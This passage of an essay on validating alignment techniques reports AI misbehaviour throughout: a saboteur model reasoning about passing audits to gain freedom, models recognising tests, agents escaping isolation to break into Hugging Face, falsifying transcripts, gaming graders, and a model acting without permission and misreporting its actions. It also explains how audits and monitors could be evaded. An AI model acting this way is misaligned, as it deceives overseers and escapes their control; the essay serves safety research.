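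More encouragingly, the agent found sabotage even in models that committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of cases on a separate test with coding data from users. An audit with thousands of conversations can therefore expose fairly rare behaviour if it is obvious when it happens.

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They don't conclude the same about subtle sabotage, such as deliberate errors that look like honest mistakes. To catch those, an auditor might have to compare a model's average performance across many tasks, and they had not seen their auditing agents do this effectively.

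The most useful finding for other developers may be that the automated agent missed two of the saboteurs when it worked alone. This is good evidence against approving a model based on an automated summary, because a concealed saboteur would be harder to find.

### Models that recognise the audit

All of these estimates could be far too optimistic for a model that can detect when it is being audited. If the model behaves well in every audit and badly elsewhere, the audit's sensitivity to it is zero, no matter how many model organisms the method has detected.

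Models sometimes notice that they are being tested, and some do so more often than before. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how researchers would score them.

One of the saboteurs in Anthropic's test shows how this could mislead an auditor. An employee ordered it to release another AI model outside the company, citing an emergency override code. In its reasoning, the saboteur recalled its hidden goal of harming Anthropic, considered whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. It then found that the code did not exist and refused, as a well-behaved model would have, so only its reasoning revealed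 that it was a saboteur.

Auditors have several replies to this objection. One is that a model has to recognise nearly every test in which it would otherwise misbehave. Suppose it would commit sabotage in 1% of an audit's 2,100 conversations, or 21 of them, and recognises each test with a probability of 90%. If the chances are independent, the probability that it gives itself away at least once is

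1 − 0.9<sup>21</sup> ≈ 89%.

This reply is weaker if the conversations share a flaw that identifies them as tests, because the model could then recognise them all. The reply also assumes that the model misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, but Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model could commit sabotage only when it is certain the situation is real.

Auditors can also read the model's reasoning, as they did with the saboteur. But METR thinks a model could learn to recognise tests or hide its goals without writing out its reasoning, since neither task is very complex. METR considers this the more serious problem with Anthropic's 2025 case, and classed it as significant rather than minor.

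Researchers can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, which increased covert harmful behaviour in the experiments that Hobbhahn reports. An auditor could therefore repeat an audit with this awareness suppressed. If the model behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. Unchanged behaviour would not confirm the original result, though, because the suppression may have been incomplete.

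METR also recommends testing how well a model can tell evaluation from deployment, preferably after fine-tuning it for this task. If even the fine-tuned version can't reliably tell them apart, the developer has some reason to trust the audit. OpenAI's training guidelines call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds above which work must stop.

Model organisms could help test these replies. Treutlein and colleagues propose building saboteurs that recognise audits and hide during them. A method that caught these saboteurs would be much better supported than one that had only caught saboteurs that didn't try to hide.

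### Decisions the evidence can support

Tests on misaligned model organisms provide strong enough evidence to decide which techniques to reject and which to improve. A mistake at this stage mostly wastes research time, and the team can correct it with a better test.

Such a test can also support a decision to delay a release. In the earlier example, with 100 misaligned models in 1,000, an audit with a sensitivity of 0.3 would flag 30 of them along with 90 sound models. A flag would raise the estimated probability that a model is misaligned from 10% to 25%. With a sensitivity of 0.9, that probability would rise to 50%. Either figure is a good reason to investigate a flagged model before releasing it, even though most flagged models might be sound. Smith and colleagues likewise think that a deception detector with any signal at all could reduce risk if developers used it to raise alerts.

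OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that poor results on alignment tests can stop a launch. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which the company's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI could act on these visible failures without knowing how sensitive its tests were to hidden goals.

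A clean audit can support a limited release if other protections remain in place and the developer can reverse the decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving the company's own staff limited use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If the company had relied on the original tests to justify a wide release, many more people would have encountered those failures.

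OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it reaches the public. During research, the company relies heavily on isolating models from the internet because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It regularly has its strongest models try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses in the isolation. This tests the safeguards without requiring an estimate of how likely a model is to be misaligned.

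Success on model organisms does not justify giving a highly capable model broad freedom to act with little supervision. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that such a model is misaligned at 10% and would accept at most 0.1%. An audit with a 10% false-alarm rate would then need to catch about 99.2% of natural failures. Showing this with 95% confidence would require a perfect score on about 370 independent organisms, and the developer would also have to be practically certain that a natural failure would resemble them.

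## Validating techniques without building misaligned models

Researchers can validate an alignment technique without model organisms when they have another source of definite answers, such as a real failure, a model that another company trained to withhold facts, a task that experts can grade, a small network with known workings, or a mathematical proof. A developer that can't show that natural failures would resemble its model organisms might do better to test its techniques on one of these.

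### Failures that have already happened

The simplest alternative is to wait until a model misbehaves and use that case. Somebody reads the record and confirms that the model cheated, flattered a user or acted without permission, which gives the developer a known case of misbehaviour. The developer can then apply a fix to the same model and count how often the behaviour recurs.

This works well for common failures. The ten failures that Chen and colleagues asked Claude to fix were already present in ordinary open models, so the team needed benchmarks but no model organisms. The team also ran week-long searches on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

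Developers now have severe cases to study as well. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their isolation during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had trained them to do this. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how the company used the incident:

- **It looked for causes in training.** OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from millions of training and test runs. In runs that contributed to the main model involved, cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems had become more common as training went on, and some of this behaviour had earned reward. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to read the original and copied it.
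- **It looked for the conditions that brought the behaviour out.** No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.
- **It built a new test.** The test measures how often a model tries to compromise outside systems during the hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products.
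- **It tried its monitors on the old transcripts.** OpenAI says that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI then restricted network access from its research systems and extended monitoring to more training runs and tests. It is also adding rewards for safe and honest behaviour to reinforcement learning and setting thresholds at which staff must step in during a run.

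The monitors' results are weaker evidence than they look, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find. The transcripts are also far from independent. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they shared plans and tools. If a monitor's results on any two of those agents had a correlation of 0.5, all 700 would provide only about as much evidence as two independent cases.

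Old transcripts also can't show how staff would respond to a warning. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, security software raised an alert about the agents' activity, and the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

A later failure gives a fairer test of the fixes because OpenAI had not used it to design its monitors. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, OpenAI had not noticed suspicious activity until six days after the break-in ended. Detection therefore seems to have improved, although the restrictions failed again.

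GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved for exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions, could provide a similar test of a training fix. Mint reports that the model was less likely to become "lazy" when a task got difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the company plans further reinforcement learning on the same underlying model. If OpenAI repeats its tests afterwards, it can compare the model before and after a fix for a failure that nobody deliberately trained into it, and check whether the laziness has returned.

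### What incidents leave uncertain

Investigators rarely have a complete record of a real failure. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident but lacked data on a small part of the activity. The transcripts were so long that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The team also found that the agents under investigation had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, so OpenAI and the team may have been describing different records.

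Such work also takes time and money. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. By comparison, Hubinger and colleagues reported that a new organism could take as little as a day to make. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR estimates a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

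The investigators may still disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both would be cheating, but a developer might need different training data to correct each behavior.

Causes are also hard to establish. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised probing, so those rewards are a likely cause, but the model learned many other things in the same runs. Jose and Stastny isolated the effect of cheating by retraining the same model with the loopholes closed. OpenAI could run a similar comparison by training a smaller model with and without the flawed tasks. The version trained on the flawed tasks would be a model organism, and a more realistic one than researchers could have designed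 without the incident.

The July transcripts may be especially useful for research on deception. The agents wrote in their reasoning about misleading the automatic scorer, so researchers can label these cases as deceptive with fair confidence. The agents also took actions that could contradict their claims, which Smith and colleagues consider an advantage of studying agents instead of chatbots. Researchers could use these cases to test a probe that uses only a model's activations, although a good score would be little evidence that the probe can detect deception the model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

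Real failures have therefore made constructed ones less necessary for work on reward hacking, flattery and unauthorised actions. Constructed failures are still just as necessary for work on failures that escape notice, because collections of incidents include only those that somebody caught. A developer who waits for incidents also has to let some harm happen, or nearly happen, before starting on a fix.

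### Models that others trained to withhold facts

Some companies have released models that conceal information they have. Chinese developers train their models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or to give false answers about them. Many of these models have open weights, which anyone can download. The developers intended this behavior, so it isn't quite a natural failure. But no alignment researcher planted it, so it should not have the side effects of a researcher's narrow fine-tuning.

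Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, turned this censorship into a test of honesty techniques:

1. An AI model wrote 960 questions about 12 sensitive topics. A censored model, Qwen3-32B, answered each one five times, and the team kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. It used 10 of these to tune the techniques and 90 for the final test.
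2. An uncensored model answered each question 20 times. The team extracted the facts from its answers and kept those that appeared at least three times and that another model had verified. This left more than 1,500 facts.
3. The team applied each technique to the censored models and counted how many of the facts they then stated or contradicted.

The known answers come from a different model, so the team also needed evidence that the censored models had learned the same facts. These models sometimes answered correctly without any special technique. They also revealed many more facts after fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, which had nothing to do with the sensitive topics. The smaller of the two main models revealed 26% of the facts across ten ordinary answers to each question, and 73% after this fine-tuning.

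The experiment also tested two methods from auditing games outside those games. Text completion, the most successful tool in AuditBench, was among the best methods here too. User persona sampling, which had come second in AuditBench, made the answers less honest than using no technique. One censored model usually stopped before it revealed anything, and the other finished the user's message and then gave another censored answer. User persona sampling may have worked better in AuditBench because the training data there made the planted behaviour so prominent that it affected even the messages an organism wrote as a user, whereas censorship mainly affects what a model writes as the assistant.

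Sparse autoencoders had helped human auditors find a planted objective, but Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that they were effective here.

The false answers were surprisingly easy to detect. The team showed each censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate. The censored models judged this almost as well as the uncensored one. Asking for a confession worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. The team excluded answers on which its measures of honesty disagreed, which probably made detection easier for every method.

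Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on organisms that had learned to keep a secret than on censored models. The censored models' developers wanted them to give certain answers, but may never have trained them to defend those answers under questioning. The detectors' better results on these models are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform on a model that is trying to avoid detection.

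The censorship may also be shallow. Placing unrelated conversations before the question made the models more honest, and so did fine-tuning on one ordinary chat dataset. Some of the successful techniques may work mainly by disrupting the censorship, as training sleeper agents to talk like pirates disrupted their planted behaviour. Still, the two best methods that need only black-box access also greatly increased honesty in three much larger models, which had all scored below 30 out of 100, although no method eliminated false answers.

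Researchers have less control over censored models than over organisms. They can't compare a censored model with an identical one without the censorship, or choose how strongly the developer trained the censorship in. Their choice of questions also affects which technique looks best. The team preferred questions that the models sometimes lied about and sometimes answered truthfully. It expected that removing the models' tendency to refuse would easily have worked best on questions they always refused.

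The testbed also covers only one kind of secret. Researchers knew in advance which subjects the models would avoid and could look up the facts. An auditor searching for a hidden goal would have neither advantage.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Researchers can also replace the dangerous problem with a safe one that resembles it. Developers may one day have to supervise AI systems that know much more than they do, and sandwiching is a way to test supervision methods now. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July incident, proposed it in 2021. The name refers to the model's position between two groups of people, as in this example:

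1. Researchers choose a subject such as medicine, in which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than doctors.
2. Ordinary people try to get correct answers from the model, using the supervision method under test.
3. Doctors, who have taken no part until then, mark the answers.

The doctors supply the known answers. Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version of this approach in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using exam questions and questions about long passages that participants had little time to read. People who could chat with an unreliable model did better than both the model alone and people without its help.

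The model in that experiment made mistakes but had no reason to hide them. A deceptive model could choose the errors that its supervisors were least likely to notice. Sandwiching also requires experts who know more than the model, so it will stop working in any subject where AI overtakes them.

Weak-to-strong tests, which Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, use a weaker AI model in place of the non-experts. They trained a weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. If the stronger model learns only to imitate the weak model, it will repeat the mistakes. But it may already be capable of doing the task better, and the labels may be enough to convey what the task is.

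Researchers measure success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

The ceiling is the stronger model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for methods that improve this score. The teacher had half a billion parameters, the student had 4 billion, and their task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

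The agents' best method also worked on maths and coding tasks, but another worked on maths and not on code. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge effectively, because they tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers.

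Substitute problems, like model organisms, can have misleading side effects. Wen and colleagues found that their agents could do well on the maths task without learning anything about supervision, because the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, the agents worked out which solutions probably came from the same AI model and which groups of solutions were usually right. The team therefore used neither task to search for methods.

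These tests can validate methods for getting good work out of a model that knows more than its supervisor. They can't show whether the same methods would work on a model that resists supervision. Testing that would require researchers to train the stronger model to resist, which would make it a misaligned model organism.

### Networks with known workings

Testing interpretability tools requires a different kind of known answer. A tool might report that a network performs a task in three steps, but researchers usually can't check this because nobody designed the steps. They can check it on a network that somebody wrote by hand.

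*Tracr*, which David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes this practical for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A researcher writes a short program, such as one that counts how often each letter appears in a word, and Tracr compiles it into weights that make a transformer carry out the same steps.

Suppose such a network has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and the program uses only three of them. If a tool for finding the relevant components identifies those three and one other, it has found every relevant head, but a quarter of the heads it reported are wrong.

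Researchers know what every component of a compiled network does, so they can count a technique's false alarms with certainty. They know less about a model organism, which may have undocumented faults from before it was made misaligned.

Compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, however, because training often spreads a calculation over many components and uses one component for several calculations. A tool could therefore pass a test on a compiled network just because that network is easy to read. *InterpBench* (2024) tries to reduce this problem by training small networks while constraining them to follow a known algorithm. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the tasks are still simple.

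Researchers can use these networks to reject a tool that can't recover even a simple calculation, but not to show that a tool would find a hidden goal in a large language model, because nobody knows how to write such a goal as a short program.

### Proofs and worst-case analysis

A proof that a network will never do a certain thing on any input within a stated range requires no examples of failure. It covers even the inputs in that range that nobody has thought to test, which would make it especially valuable against hidden triggers.

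One method calculates the highest and lowest value that each part of a network can produce. If an input *x* lies between 0 and 1, for instance, then 2*x* + 1 must lie between 1 and 3. A program can carry these limits through the layers to the output. If the highest possible output is below the level that would cause harm, the network is safe for every input in the range.

The limits can become too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons both output *x*, which is between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only the limits will calculate a range from −1 to 1. In a network with many layers, such errors accumulate until the calculation rules out almost nothing.

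More exact methods avoid this but take much longer. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of experimental networks for preventing aircraft collisions, with only a few hundred neurons each.

Besides size, another obstacle is specifying the property to prove. Katz and colleagues could state in numbers which advice the network should give when another aircraft was in a certain position, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not mislead the user". A proof about a simpler property could be correct and still leave out the failure that matters.

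Worst-case analysis, which underlies the safeguards argument in a safety case, avoids some of these difficulties by assuming that the model is misaligned. Suppose a company reviews a random 10% of a model's actions, and the model would need 30 harmful actions to do serious damage. The chance that reviewers see none of the 30 is

0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 4%.

To rely on this figure, the company has to assume that the model can't predict which actions reviewers will see, that reviewers recognise a harmful action when they see one, and that no single action can do the damage.

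The July incident shows how such an assumption can fail. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had flaws nobody at OpenAI knew about. Even a logically valid argument based on the agents' isolation would have had a false premise. OpenAI concluded that developers need several independent controls, because they should never assume that any single control is fully robust. If two controls each fail 10% of the time, both will fail together only 1% of the time, provided they share no weaknesses.

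Developers can test some of these assumptions without a misaligned model. Security experts can try to escape the isolation themselves, and staff can slip known harmful actions into the reviewers' queue. To find out whether a model would disguise its actions better than people do, the developer would need a model that was trying to, which would usually mean building a model organism.

### Which techniques still need organisms

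The alternatives differ mainly in how much researchers can control and whether they reach failures that nobody has noticed.

| Test material | Source of the known answer | Realism | Control | Cost | Reach to hidden failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | Researchers planted the failure | Uncertain, varies with the training recipe | High | Usually low | Failures that someone can imagine and plant |
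| Natural failures | Somebody caught the model | High | Low | Low for common failures, high for major incidents | None until someone notices the failure |
| Censored models | Facts from an uncensored model | Fairly high for withheld facts | Limited | Low | Secrets on subjects researchers already know |
| Sandwiching and weak-to-strong tests | Experts or correct labels | Fair for honest mistakes, poor for deception | High | Moderate | None, because the model hides nothing on purpose |
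| Networks with known workings | The program behind the network | Low | Nearly complete | Low | Simple mechanisms only |
| Proofs and worst-case analysis | Mathematics and stated assumptions | As good as the assumptions | Not applicable | Very high for proofs about large models | Every case the assumptions cover |

Developers can now validate training fixes for flattery, reward hacking and unauthorised actions without model organisms, because they have real cases and can count how often the behaviour occurs before and after a fix. They can validate monitors for openly harmful actions in much the same way, although a handful of incidents is too few to estimate a monitor's sensitivity reliably. Organisms can still speed up this work (the weak claim) by letting a team isolate causes and rehearse failures before they happen.

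Researchers can use censored models to partly test techniques for drawing out withheld facts. They can test methods for supervising more knowledgeable models as long as the model is making honest mistakes. They can soundly test interpretability tools only on small networks.

No alternative to model organisms can yet measure how often an auditing method would find a hidden goal, or whether a training fix has removed strategic deception or taught the model to hide it. Researchers can't run tests on natural cases that nobody has caught, and the other substitutes don't include a model that is trying to conceal its misalignment. A proof could cover such a model in principle, but nobody can state the required property precisely or prove it for a large network. For these techniques, the strong claim is close to true at present, and developers have to rely on organisms despite the doubts about transfer.

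Researchers can reduce those doubts a little by also testing techniques on the alternatives. A team could develop an auditing tool on organisms, then try it on censored models before trusting it with a new model. For user persona sampling, this would have taken little effort and exposed a weakness that AuditBench's overall success rates did not show.
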